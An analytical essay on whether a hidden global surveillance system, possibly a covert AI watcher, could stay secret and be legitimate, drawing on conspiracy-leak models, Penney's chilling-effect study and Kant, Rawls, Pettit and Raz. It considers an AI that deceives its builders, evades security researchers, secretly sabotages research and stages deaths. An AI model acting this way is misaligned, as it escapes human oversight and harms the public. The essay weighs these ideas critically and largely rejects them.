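The AI researcher Ben Goertzel openly proposed an "AI Nanny" in a 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* It would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, guard against threats such as dangerous nanotechnology, and hold back more powerful AI until people had solved the safety problems. As the title implies, people would debate whether to build it.

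An acknowledged nanny could question suspects, publish its rules and take tips, and governments could sign treaties about it. It would only need to watch and intervene well. A protector god must do the same work with fewer tools while also deceiving engineers, statisticians and foreign intelligence services indefinitely. The need to stay hidden accounts for much of the difference between the "mildly superhuman" ability a nanny requires and the near-omnipotence a protector god requires.

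### How long people could keep the secret

Until such an AI exists, human beings would have to run a covert system, and some of them would talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. He assumes that each of *N* insiders has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak is enough. The chance of exposure within *t* years is then:

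*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*[1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person leaks in a year, calculated as it was for Szilard's secret. Grimes uses it as a yearly rate of exposure, and the exponential converts that rate into the chance of exposure within *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p* from three real conspiracies that insiders had exposed. In one, American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis at Tuskegee. In another, the FBI used unsound forensic tests. The third was PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, took six years as the time to exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least a half. These figures give a *p* of at least 4.09 in a million per person per year. Tuskegee gave almost the same figure, and the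 FBI case gave one about 60 times higher.

If 100,000 people ran a covert surveillance system, slightly more than the Stasi employed, the chance of exposure at the PRISM rate would reach 50 per cent after about 2.1 years and 95 per cent after about 8.9. The next table gives the time to a 50 per cent chance for other numbers of insiders, including 23,400, the number of officers needed at the lowest false-alarm rate considered earlier.

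| People who know | At the PRISM leak rate | At the FBI leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 23,400 | 7.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years |
| 100 | 1,700 years | 29 years |

The repeated 0.7 is an artifact of the formula, which caps the rate at one exposure per unit of time, so the answer changes slightly with the unit. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses a weekly leak rate instead, which lowers the 2.1 years to about 1.7.

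The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, points out that some of the original curves showed the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed conspiracy can't become secret again. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. The results for a constant staff, including those in the table, stay the same.

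The data are a bigger problem. Robbins objects that Grimes had only three cases and guessed the number of insiders in each. Perhaps only hundreds of people, or even tens, knew about PRISM. If the number was 300, the leak rate per insider was about 100 times higher than Grimes assumed. Grimes deliberately chose large numbers to keep his estimated leak rate low, so if they were too large, big secrets would leak even sooner than his results suggest.

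But the sample includes only failed conspiracies, which biases the estimate in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, stresses that nobody can count the successful ones. He adds that agencies divide up their plans so that few people understand the whole, and that a leak may not expose a plan because people may not believe it. Snowden had documents to support his claims, but an employee who announced without evidence that a hidden network was ruining strangers' batteries would sound deluded.

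Pozen gives a reason to expect very deep secrets to leak more than shallow ones. An official who objects to a deep secret has fewer colleagues to complain to without giving it away, and so may see no alternative to making it public. Pozen thinks this explains why Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the *New York Times* about the Bush administration's Terrorist Surveillance Program.

The British codebreakers provide a check from outside Grimes's sample. Around 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations near the end of the war, and the British public didn't learn what they had achieved until 1974. At the PRISM rate, a group of that size has about a 35 per cent chance of keeping a secret for 29 years. At the FBI rate, it has practically no chance. The PRISM rate is therefore believable for disciplined people who think their work is vital, and a covert police force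 might recruit such people. However, a spy told the Soviet Union about Bletchley during the war, so the work stayed secret for decades only from the public. A covert global police force would have to deceive foreign intelligence services as well.

The model is too crude to distinguish two years from five, but its estimate that a large staff would eventually be exposed is more reliable. If the true leak rate were ten times lower than the PRISM estimate, a staff of 100,000 would still have an even chance of exposure within about 17 years, and a 98 per cent chance within a century. A government could keep the secret longer by telling most employees a cover story, since only those who know the truth count as insiders. But Grimes calculates that to keep the risk below 5 per cent for a century, no more than 125 people can know.

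### A watcher without staff

If an AI did all the watching, this calculation would no longer include officers, but it would still include the people who built the AI. If 100 builders knew its purpose, the chance that one of them exposed it within 40 years would be about 1.6 per cent at the PRISM rate and 62 per cent at the FBI rate, ignoring deaths. That range is too wide to give much guidance, though the model does show that a small team might plausibly keep quiet, which a large staff can't. The number of people who knew would fall to zero only if the AI took up its role without its builders' knowledge, and it would then have to deceive the people best placed to inspect it.

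The system's physical traces would be hard to hide at first. At the price Patel used for security cameras, examining one frame every ten seconds for each of 8.3 billion people would cost about US$2.6 trillion a year, and nobody could conceal that much computing. If the price really fell tenfold every year, the annual cost would be about US$2.6 billion after three years, which a large company or intelligence agency might hide in its budget.

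The recordings would still have to leave people's devices unless the AI analysed them there. Even poor video, at half a megabit per second for sixteen waking hours, comes to 3.6 gigabytes a day, and phone owners would notice it in their data bills and flat batteries. Sound alone might need only about 115 megabytes a day. If the AI analysed recordings on the phone and sent out only the alarms, its software would be on billions of devices, and security researchers, who regularly take such devices apart, could find it.

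Failed attacks would leave evidence too. If the watcher killed 8,000 would-be attackers a year in staged accidents, their deaths would go unnoticed among the roughly 60 million that occur each year, but police searching their homes would keep finding half-built weapons. If it only broke their equipment, thousands of angry people would know their attempts had failed, and some would tell each other what had happened. Pozen describes how intelligence analysts fit innocuous fragments together until they can see the whole, and he warns that even minor disclosures can be illuminating when a secret starts out deep.

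If everyone knew the recipe, the absence of attacks would itself be evidence of a hidden watcher. Suppose that without a watcher, the chance of a year with no attack is one in 1,000, and that a careful person initially puts the chance that a watcher exists at one in a million. After two years without an attack, she should put it at about 50%, provided she has ruled out other explanations. One other explanation is that the recipe doesn't work. A government could check by testing the recipe in a desert, so to stay hidden the watcher would have to sabotage the test too.

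The system would have a much better chance of staying hidden if it acted before the discovery of a black ball became public. Scientists are used to samples that spoil and experiments that fail for no apparent reason. If the system secretly sabotaged every group approaching such a discovery, outsiders might conclude that the problem was simply hard, and there would be no attempted attacks to explain. But it would have to recognize the danger before the specialists did, find every group, and continue the sabotage without any of them noticing that sound methods always failed. It would therefore have to understand the science better than anyone working on it.

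The system might survive partial discovery. Pozen describes "open secrets", which a government refuses to confirm although everybody knows them. People in Stalin's Soviet Union knew that certain acts could send them to a labour camp, although no list of those acts was published. If the system were partly exposed, the public might similarly be sure that something was punishing certain kinds of research or behaviour but not know which kinds. People would then avoid many harmless things out of caution.

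Tags that everyone openly wears can't be part of a deep secret, and neither can rules that people are supposed to obey. The reason for the rules could be kept secret for a while, but the bans would have to be broader and there would be fewer useful tips. A covert system with a large human staff might last a few years, or perhaps a couple of decades if they were unusually disciplined. That would be long enough for a temporary emergency but not for a permanent vulnerability. Hiding a worldwide system for generations would take an AI, so far only imagined, that could outwit scientists, security researchers and rival governments at the same time.

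## The case for concealing it

Bostrom never proposes a hidden system, so the case for one has to draw on his remarks about other problems, on evidence of how people behave once they learn of surveillance, and on an old dispute among moral philosophers. Some of the arguments support hiding only the details of a public system, while others, if they work, support hiding its existence.

### When the explanation is the weapon

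If a government wants to watch everyone, people will ask why. In the world of easy nukes, a full answer would tell them how to destroy a city. Even a vague answer could be dangerous. If the surveillance started a week after a biology conference, curious people would read the conference papers. Bostrom argues that the world may respond too late to a black ball partly because specific explanations "cannot be widely provided". If the system were secret, nobody would ask for an explanation, so officials wouldn't have to choose between lying and giving a hint.

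*The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb tested how well a government can protect an idea of this kind. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a way to use a fission explosion to set off a much larger fusion explosion. *The Christian Science Monitor* called their method perhaps the American government's most jealously guarded military secret for 28 years, although the Soviet Union, China, Britain and France had meanwhile discovered or stolen it. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who opposed nuclear weapons, pieced the idea together from interviews and unclassified literature. He described it broadly, with some errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Twenty Years After* (1999).

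In 1979 the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* from printing his article. Judge Robert Warren first asked the magazine to leave out the secret material. When that failed, he granted a preliminary injunction. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, a newspaper report from the time, described this as the first time an American court had in effect censored the press. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. The Progressive* counts it among the few American rulings that have blocked a story before publication. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* then published the article.

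The lawsuit also helped confirm that Morland was right. According to one affidavit, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, some of his lines described "very qualitatively" the idea behind the first successful hydrogen bombs. A foreign engineer who was unsure whether to trust a journalist's account could now rely on a sworn statement.

Morland had a political reason for publishing. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he argued that when a few designated "experts" can declare topics off-limits, the nuclear establishment can "conduct business as usual". His complaint applies even if the secret is dangerous, because the secrecy rule also protects officials from challenge. A government would give the public the same explanation whether it was hiding a terrible recipe or only its own ambition.

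As far as anyone knows, the article didn't help anybody build a hydrogen bomb. This is weak evidence that openness is safe, because the idea is useless without a fission bomb. The episode is better evidence that outsiders can reconstruct a secret from public sources, and that a government may confirm their guess by trying to silence them.

Information hazards are a good reason to hide the recipe, and also to hide what the monitoring software looks for, since that could give much of the recipe away. But they justify hiding the system itself only if its existence points to a particular danger. The existence of a system that a government rushes into service during a crisis might well do so, but not that of a system built years in advance against whatever technology might turn up. The early system would guard against the general risk described in the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom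 has already explained in a public journal. A government therefore has less reason to hide the system if it builds it early.

Someone outside the government would still have to check that the recipe is real. A legislature could choose, say, 50 judges and scientists to examine it in secret. Over ten years, they would add about a 0.2 per cent chance of exposure at the leak rate Grimes estimated from PRISM, or about 11 per cent at the rate from his FBI case. That is a serious risk if one leaked sentence could let someone destroy cities, but the engineers who program the software would have to know the recipe too.

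### Keeping attackers careless

Attackers who know about the surveillance can plan around it, but if they don't know, they may order materials in their own names and discuss the plan at home. This argument applies most strongly to the apocalyptic residual, whom visible cameras wouldn't deter anyway.

However, anyone planning mass murder already has reason to hide from the ordinary police. Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan had no telephone or internet connection, and he sent messages by courier. Concealing the surveillance would help only when attackers skipped precautions because they underestimated it. The missing connections also helped draw American analysts' attention to the house, since it was large and expensive. An open system could use such gaps much more because it could treat a missing tag as an alarm.

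A rough comparison shows how much evasion would make secrecy worthwhile. Suppose there would be 8,000 attempts a year, and that a covert system stops all of them except those by people who don't use the internet. If those people number a billion and are as likely as anyone else to attack, about 960 attempts succeed. An open system covers everybody and, on the earlier assumption, discourages half of all attempts, which leaves 4,000. It does worse than the covert system only if more than 24 per cent of the remaining attackers evade it. If it discourages nobody, that threshold falls to 12 per cent.

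Neither system is nearly reliable enough for a severe vulnerability. For any system that depends on existing devices, the loss of coverage probably matters more than the carelessness of attackers, but the comparison would change completely if a hidden AI could see everyone.

A government can also keep attackers guessing without hiding the whole system. Americans know that armed air marshals travel on some flights, but not which ones. Cryptographers go further and follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Surveillance can't fully meet that standard, because someone who knows exactly which movements raise an alarm can avoid them. But a system that fails as soon as people learn it exists is fragile, and its operators may not notice when attackers have found out.

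### Behaving as if nobody were watching

Bostrom worries that people who think everything they do is "on the record" will stop saying anything provocative. Secrecy seems to solve this problem completely, because people who don't know they are being recorded speak as freely as they did before, while the policing still protects the public.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found some evidence that the chilling effect of surveillance depends on people knowing about it. He compared how often people read 48 sensitive English Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed PRISM. The articles matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They were viewed more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before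 the disclosures and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the two lines and the change in slope.

| Articles | Immediate change in monthly views | Change relative to May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | −995,085 | More than −30 per cent |
| The same without "Hamas" | −693,617 | Just under −25 per cent |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | −225,867 | About −26 per cent |
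| All of English Wikipedia | −1.5 billion | About −15 per cent |

Penney removed the "Hamas" article because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its readership. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with an average of about 72,000 outside the two war months. Removing it was reasonable, but it affects the result. Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is that a monthly gain of about 41,000 views became a monthly loss of about 26,000 after June 2013. The trend doesn't change significantly if the "Hamas" article is included.

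Wikipedia as a whole also lost readers that month, as the last row of the table shows, which is a reason for caution. Penney subtracts this 15 per cent fall and attributes the remaining 10 points or so to the disclosures. He also looked at 25 articles about domestic security agencies, which should have worried readers less, and found no significant drop. But when he left out two that had extreme view counts in some months, the other 23 fell by 90,921 views, roughly a fifth. That drop was no longer statistically significant after he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the one before. The fall in the terrorism articles remained significant after the same correction.

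The study therefore makes some self-censorship likely but leaves its size very uncertain. Penney had no true control group, because PRISM might have affected anyone. He couldn't tell where the readers lived or whether they found the same information elsewhere. Self-reports weakly support the same conclusion. He asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, and their answers averaged 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5.

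Supporters of concealment can point out that PRISM ran for about six years before the public heard of it, and that people kept reading about dirty bombs until then. But the decline Penney measured followed the exposure of a secret programme, so it doesn't show how readers would have reacted to one that the government had announced, explained and limited by law. They might have been just as wary, or reassured by knowing what the government did with its records. If exposure is likely, secrecy mostly postpones the self-censorship, perhaps by only a few years if the covert staff is large.

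Concealment would also sacrifice one of the benefits Bostrom expects from surveillance. He thinks a system that nearly eliminated crime could foster trust and allow forms of social life that fear now prevents. But the system couldn't reassure people who had never heard of it. They would become more trusting only slowly, as they noticed crime falling.

Surveillance that nobody ever discovers may still wrong people, even if it doesn't change how they feel or behave. Suppose a landlord films his tenant in her bedroom for a year, shows the film to no one and then destroys it. She lives exactly as she would have otherwise, yet most people would say that he wronged her, because it was for her to decide who saw her there.

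American courts have been reluctant to hear complaints about such intrusions. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whom the army might have been watching argued that its data-gathering chilled their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or threat of harm. It relied on that decision when it dismissed *Clapper v. Amnesty International* in February 2013, four months before the PRISM disclosures. Both rulings concerned who may sue and did not settle whether the surveillance was wrong. Penney reports that the law professor Neil Richards calls the result a "brutal paradox", because people must prove that secret surveillance has harmed them when only the government knows whom it watched.

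A defender of the watcher could accept that it wrongs everybody slightly and reply that it saves millions of lives. That may be a good reply, but the defender must then give up the attractive idea that surveillance is harmless as long as nobody notices it, and show that an open system couldn't save the same lives.

### Acting before people agree

Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, voters would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He writes that without such obvious proof, the will to act "may never materialize". If the black ball is a pathogen that can kill billions after one release, the first convincing proof might be the catastrophe itself. Someone who saw the danger early could conclude that asking permission would mean waiting until it was too late.

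Bostrom remarks that a dominant superpower could impose a scheme on everyone else. His remark seems to support this conclusion, since he notes that the hypothesis doesn't require "only fully legitimate means".

In this remark, Bostrom is explaining only what follows from the hypothesis, and he adds that legitimate means may be attractive for other reasons. He is also discussing force, which is very different from concealment. If a superpower forced people in other countries to wear freedom tags, those people would know they were being monitored.

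Urgency is a much better reason for acting without consent than for hiding the action afterwards. An ambulance crew may treat an unconscious patient without asking her, but when she wakes up they tell her what they did. A government could switch on a surveillance system within an hour and inform the public the next day, even if it had to withhold the recipe for the dangerous technology. And since the system would take years to build, there would be time to ask voters beforehand whether they wanted it and when officials should be allowed to use it. If they refused and the government hid the system from them, it would be doing so because it had failed to persuade them, not because it lacked time.

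Voters can be wrong, and their refusal would not reduce the danger, but an official who overrules them in secret can be wrong too. Bostrom describes a reason to expect such mistakes, which he and two colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, only one of them has to misjudge the evidence for the step to be taken. Bostrom uses the idea to explain why somebody is likely to publish a dangerous secret, but it applies equally to building a secret policing system. If ten governments or companies could each build one, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it must, the chance that at least one would do so is 65 per cent. They could reduce that chance by comparing their evidence, but this is hard while each is hiding its plans from the others.

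### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

All these arguments assume that an act can become better because few people know about it. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made this a general claim in *The Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Publicity changes an act's effects. One harmless lie from a doctor may make a patient happier if nobody learns of it, but if everyone does, patients stop believing doctors. The lie could therefore be right only as long as it stays secret.

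Sidgwick considered whether utilitarians may make exceptions to ordinary moral rules. *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2013) summarizes him as dividing society into enlightened utilitarians, who can live by refined and complicated rules that allow exceptions, and everybody else. He added that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret". Philosophers call such a moral doctrine esoteric, meaning that only some people should know it or live by it.

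Many philosophers have rejected the idea, and Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that the idea follows from consequentialism, the wider family of theories that judge acts by their results. If only results matter, and secrecy can improve them, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly or recommend in public.

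The logic is hard to fault if one accepts the starting point. Concealing the system could be right on this view if running it openly would reveal the weapon, help attackers and frighten ordinary people into silence. The theory doesn't show that any of this would happen. It only removes the objection that hiding the system is wrong in itself.

The acts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer have in mind are right only if virtually nobody will find out about them, which is a demanding condition. A covert police force with 100,000 employees would probably fail to meet it within a few years, and the damage to public trust would then count against the original decision. A hidden AI with a handful of silent builders might meet it. But the builders would have to judge their own chances of staying hidden, and anyone who has already decided that the world needs watching has a motive to be optimistic.

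Even defending esoteric morality can make a person's other public statements harder to trust. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, suspects that Singer publicly asks people to give only about a tenth of their income to charity because the much larger sum that utilitarianism requires would put them off. Caplan offers no direct proof in that essay, and a modest target may raise more money. But a reader who knows that Singer defends secrecy can't easily rule out Caplan's explanation. Officials who accepted the doctrine would have the same problem whenever they denied that a surveillance system existed. Singer himself hasn't kept the doctrine secret. In an interview reproduced in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, he recommends the book in which he and de Lazari-Radek devote a chapter to it.

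The philosopher Brad Hooker, whose theory de Lazari-Radek and Singer had attacked, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). As a rule-consequentialist, he asks which rules would have the best results if people generally accepted them, rather than which act would have the best results. He requires these rules to be suitable for being "widely known and explicitly recognized", so that parents can teach them and people can use them to justify their behaviour to one another.

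Some secrets pass this test easily. A society can teach its children that the police may hide the names of undercover officers, and the rule works just as well when everybody knows it. But if people learned of a rule that let governments secretly watch everyone whenever they thought it best, they would suspect a hidden watcher at all times and lose the freedom of behaviour that was supposed to justify the secrecy.

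De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that Hooker has shown which rules are fit to teach, but that the right act may still be one that no teachable rule allows. The dispute is then about whether morality has to be something people can use to justify themselves to each other. Cholbi (2020) points out in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* that the esoteric side has to accept a gap between what people have good reason to believe and what they morally ought to believe. A concealed watcher would make that gap very wide. If a citizen examined the evidence carefully and correctly concluded that something was monitoring her, the watcher's own justification would imply that it would be better if she did not believe it.

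## Whether unannounced power can be legitimate

People could object that nobody had authorised a secret surveillance programme, even if the danger were real and the programme worked well and harmed almost no one. Suppose a man secretly copies his neighbour's key and lets himself in every night to check that she has turned off the gas. He has no right to do this, even if he takes nothing, prevents two fires in ten years and does more good than harm.

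Political philosophers distinguish between whether a system is justified and whether it is legitimate. It is justified if the good it does outweighs the harm. It is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which on most accounts depends partly on its relationship to the people it governs. Social scientists also call a government legitimate if its subjects merely believe it has this right. Bostrom seems to use the word in this second sense when he writes that some people may perceive a global authority as less legitimate because it would be so remote from individuals and their cultures. People can't have beliefs about a system they have never heard of, so a secret one could be legitimate only in the philosophers' sense.

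### Whether secrecy is wrong in itself

Hardly anyone thinks all political secrecy is wrong. Most democracies use secret ballots, and few citizens feel wronged because they don't know how their neighbours voted. John Stuart Mill generally opposed secret ballots. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains, he thought voters had a duty to serve the public interest and should therefore vote where the public could see and criticize them. But he accepted secret ballots where powerful people could punish voters for their choices.

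The same countries usually make their legislators vote openly, perhaps because a legislator has more power than an ordinary voter. If so, secrecy is less objectionable when it protects weak people from strong ones than when rulers use it against their subjects. A concealed watcher would have far more power than any legislator and hide far more.

Closed meetings can also be useful. James Madison defended the secrecy of the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787, because delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to defend their first opinions. But the secrecy covered only the delegates' discussions. The convention then published its draft, and the states debated whether to accept it.

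Zinkin (2016) takes a stricter view, finding in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims, or principles of action, secret. Christine Korsgaard had argued that people may sometimes sidestep the moral law when they face evil, but Zinkin thinks they should respond to it with openness. The duty applies only to principles, so a government could announce that it stops anyone who prepares a mass killing without explaining how to carry one out.

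### Kant's publicity test

Kant's test for political action, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A maxim can fail this test because announcing it would defeat its purpose or provoke everyone to oppose the plan.

One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour because it divides the larger state's territory. If the large state announced this policy, other small states would unite against it. Another is a state that claims the right to attack a growing neighbour before the neighbour has done it any harm. Announcing this claim would only make the neighbour strike sooner. Kant concludes that both policies are unjust.

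The concealed watcher seems to fail Kant's test if it depends on nobody knowing about it. But Kant didn't mean to forbid every secret, and his test applies to the principle behind an action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a surprise police raid on the mafia wouldn't work if the state announced the date. That doesn't make the raid unjust, because the state can safely announce that its police sometimes arrive without warning.

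Passing Kant's publicity test doesn't prove that a policy is just. Kant warns that "no one who has decidedly superior power needs to conceal his plans." A king who can crush any revolt can announce that he will execute its leaders without endangering his plans, and the more powerful a despot is, the more of his policies pass the test.

Oddly, a much more dangerous watcher might pass this test more easily. A weak watcher has trouble passing, because attackers who knew about it could evade it. An all-powerful one could announce itself publicly and still stop every attack. But its builders would then need some reason for hiding it other than that attackers would escape. One obvious possible reason is that they expect ordinary people to object.

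In his 1996 essay "The Publicity Principle", the legal philosopher David Luban suggests that when publicity would defeat a policy, this is a sign of injustice only if the people who would defeat it have at least partly good moral grounds. Would-be mass murderers have no such grounds for evading surveillance, so hiding the system from them isn't suspicious in itself. Citizens who would shut it down because they don't want it in their homes probably do have such grounds. Whether a hidden system is suspect could therefore depend on which group its builders feared, and in practice they would probably fear both.

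### Rules that could be announced and rules that are

Whether a maxim passes also depends on how precisely it is stated. "An AI listens through every phone and sabotages anyone it suspects" wouldn't survive publication for long. "The authorities may use secret means to prevent mass murder" would, and many governments already say something similar. A government could even announce that it does whatever is best, which would rule out nothing.

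Luban discusses a similar problem with courts that secretly aim at peace but let people think they aim at justice, because people accept rulings more readily when they seem just. This policy would fail if it were announced. But officials could safely announce the more general principle that they may disguise one legitimate goal as another whenever that works best. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, nothing in Kant settles how general a maxim should be. A sensible minimum is that people should be able to tell from the announced rule what might happen to them.

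A watcher that forbids only mass murder has a good initial claim to legitimacy, because every criminal code already prohibits mass murder, so people know the rule and can obey it. MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, considers requiring every secret law to help enforce public ones. The watcher would meet this requirement, which MacIntosh thinks may be too strict because some public laws are bad and a good leader might secretly undermine racist ones.

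Besides the ban on mass murder, the watcher needs rules about how likely an attack must be before it acts, what it may do to a suspect, and what happens to everything else it records. If it were like Tegmark's protector god, it would also have a rule about how many people to let die to avoid being noticed. Nearly everyone supports the ban, but far fewer would support killing anybody with a 1 per cent chance of planning a mass murder and making the death look like an accident.

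A rule that could survive publication is also different from one that has. Officials who privately ask themselves whether the public would accept a policy are judging their own work. Luban advises making it more likely that policies will actually face the public. Mill similarly thought that publicity makes people decide, before they act, how they would defend themselves if called to account.

The evidence that publicity improves people's motives is mixed. The political theorist Jon Elster expects politicians who speak in public to hide their selfish motives and, after enough repetition, to start believing their own high-minded arguments. But Daniel Naurin's study of industry lobbyists in the European Union suggested that they appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Even if publicity doesn't improve officials' motives, it lets other people object, which officials can't replicate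 by privately imagining how the public would respond.

Defenders of concealment can reply that the public would object for bad reasons and that a few wise people should decide. Luban points out that leaders aren't necessarily wise just because both leaders and wise people are few. One has to look at how the leaders got their positions. A concealed watcher would get its position because some team built it first and was willing to act without permission, and neither is a sign of good judgment.

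### Agreeing to the ban and agreeing to the watching

People might seem to have already consented, in effect, to secret preventive policing, because Bostrom's argument covers only acts that almost everybody opposes. On this view, people want to prevent mass murder, so they would agree to the policing if someone could safely explain it to them.

Bostrom adds that "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should disapprove as well, which gives powerful people's opinions extra weight. That makes sense as a condition for political stability, but it can't help make the system legitimate, because already having power doesn't give people a greater right to decide how others may be watched.

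People can support the ban without agreeing to be monitored to enforce it. Nearly everyone disapproves of burglary, but they haven't agreed to have police officers stationed in their homes. Suppose that 99 per cent of people support the ban, that 70 per cent of those would accept universal monitoring to enforce it, and that half of those would accept monitoring that nobody told them about. Only about 35 per cent of people would then support secret monitoring. These figures are invented, but support must shrink at every step where some people accept the end but reject the means.

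The danger to each person may be too small to support the claim, which a defender might make, that these people are irrational because anyone who wants to survive must want whatever is necessary for survival. If one preventable black ball occurs every thousand years, as in the earlier illustration, and kills 15 per cent of the population, the average person's yearly risk of dying from one is 1.5 in 10,000. Road accidents, which kill about 1.2 million people a year, pose roughly the same risk, and few people would accept a camera in every bedroom to end road deaths.

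The comparison leaves out how much worse the collapse of civilization would be than the same number of separate deaths. And if the black ball killed everyone, the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000. Many reasonable people would accept surveillance to avoid that, but others could reasonably refuse it, especially at the lower risk. Asking what reasonable people would agree to therefore doesn't give a single answer.

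Even if it were clear that citizens would agree to secret policing, that wouldn't be the same as consent. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". An ambulance crew has to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but a government has time to ask its citizens.

MacIntosh thinks that asking isn't always the best way to find out what the public wants. Experts could poll people privately, or representatives could act on what he calls the public's "true wills". For example, he reports that Canadian party leaders have long had a little-known pact to keep the death penalty out of parliament, because they expect that a horrible crime would inflame voters into supporting something they don't really believe in.

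The pact is much less secret than a concealed watcher would be. Canadians don't know why the death penalty so rarely reaches a vote, but they know that their country doesn't have it, and anyone who wants it back can campaign for it, join a party or found one. People under a concealed watcher wouldn't know there was anything to campaign against.

### What the main theories of legitimacy require

A concealed watcher therefore has difficulty qualifying as legitimate under most theories, though for different reasons. A consequentialist can object to each of them.

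John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He required that everyone would know the chosen principles and know that everyone else accepted them. According to Hooker's *Publicity in morality*, Rawls traced this condition through the philosopher Kurt Baier to Kant. Rawls also thought that political power must be justified by reasons that free and equal citizens can reasonably accept. One argument for this is that people have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the constraints on their lives.

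The watcher's purpose, preventing mass murder, is about as acceptable as any could be, but people can't endorse a constraint they have never heard of. Rawls also held that a government may limit freedom of conscience to protect public order only on evidence that everyone can accept, and officials who must hide a recipe for mass murder can't show people their best evidence. The consequentialist replies that people who have been killed can't endorse anything either, and that nearly everyone would go on living under public laws without ever meeting the watcher. This reply is strong if the only alternative is extinction, but weak if a public system would have worked.

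Bernard Williams objected to "Government House utilitarianism" because he thought that rulers who live by one morality and teach their subjects another are managing people instead of reasoning with them. A colonial governor's subjects at least knew that he governed them. Luban calls Sidgwick's further step, hiding the fact that anything is hidden, "conspiratorial utilitarianism," and a secret global police force would take the same step.

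MacIntosh's argument shows what Williams disliked. One of MacIntosh's two conditions for a secret law is that it would be part of the best possible deal for everyone, but some people are "incorrigibly too stupid or ignorant" to see this, or too weak-willed to stick to it. (The other is a war between groups that no arrangement could satisfy.) The watcher's builders could defend themselves without insulting anybody by saying that one person in a million is dangerous and that they can't inform the rest without informing him. That is a decent reason to keep the recipe secret, but it doesn't explain why the others can't know that somebody is watching.

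In his later political writings, Williams argued that a state owes a justification to each person it coerces, and that a person's acceptance doesn't count if the coercion itself produced it. This is a further difficulty for unannounced power. A watcher could make the public content by quietly disrupting campaigns against surveillance, but that contentment wouldn't show that the watcher's power was legitimate.

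Philip Pettit, who defends the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks people can lack freedom even if nobody ever interferes with them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that somebody has the power to interfere in a person's choices without being under that person's control. A watcher able to stop any act on earth would dominate everyone, even if it were gentle.

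Engineers might design the AI so that it could act only against mass murder. This would help, but if they alone could decide whether to keep the restriction, people would have the engineers as masters.

Pettit's theory also supplies an argument for preventive policing. In a world of easy nukes, anyone with some glass and a battery would have the power to destroy a city, which is also domination. A consequentialist can say that one careful watcher is better than 8,000 reckless ones. Pettit could agree that people need protection from one another, since he wants a state strong enough to provide it. But he would insist that citizens control the protector, which they can't do if they don't know it exists.

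Joseph Raz's theory looks more promising for the watcher because it doesn't require consent. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people are more likely to do what they have reason to do when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgment. A pharmacist who knows more about drug interactions than her customers has this kind of authority over their doses. Raz adds that on some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

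A superhuman AI might well know better than anyone which experiments could end civilization. But Raz also says that people must be able to find out that an authority is legitimate, even if they never do, because otherwise they can't reliably follow its directives. The concealed watcher gives no directives that people can recognize. It makes parcels disappear and batteries fail, which doesn't help anyone follow reasons better.

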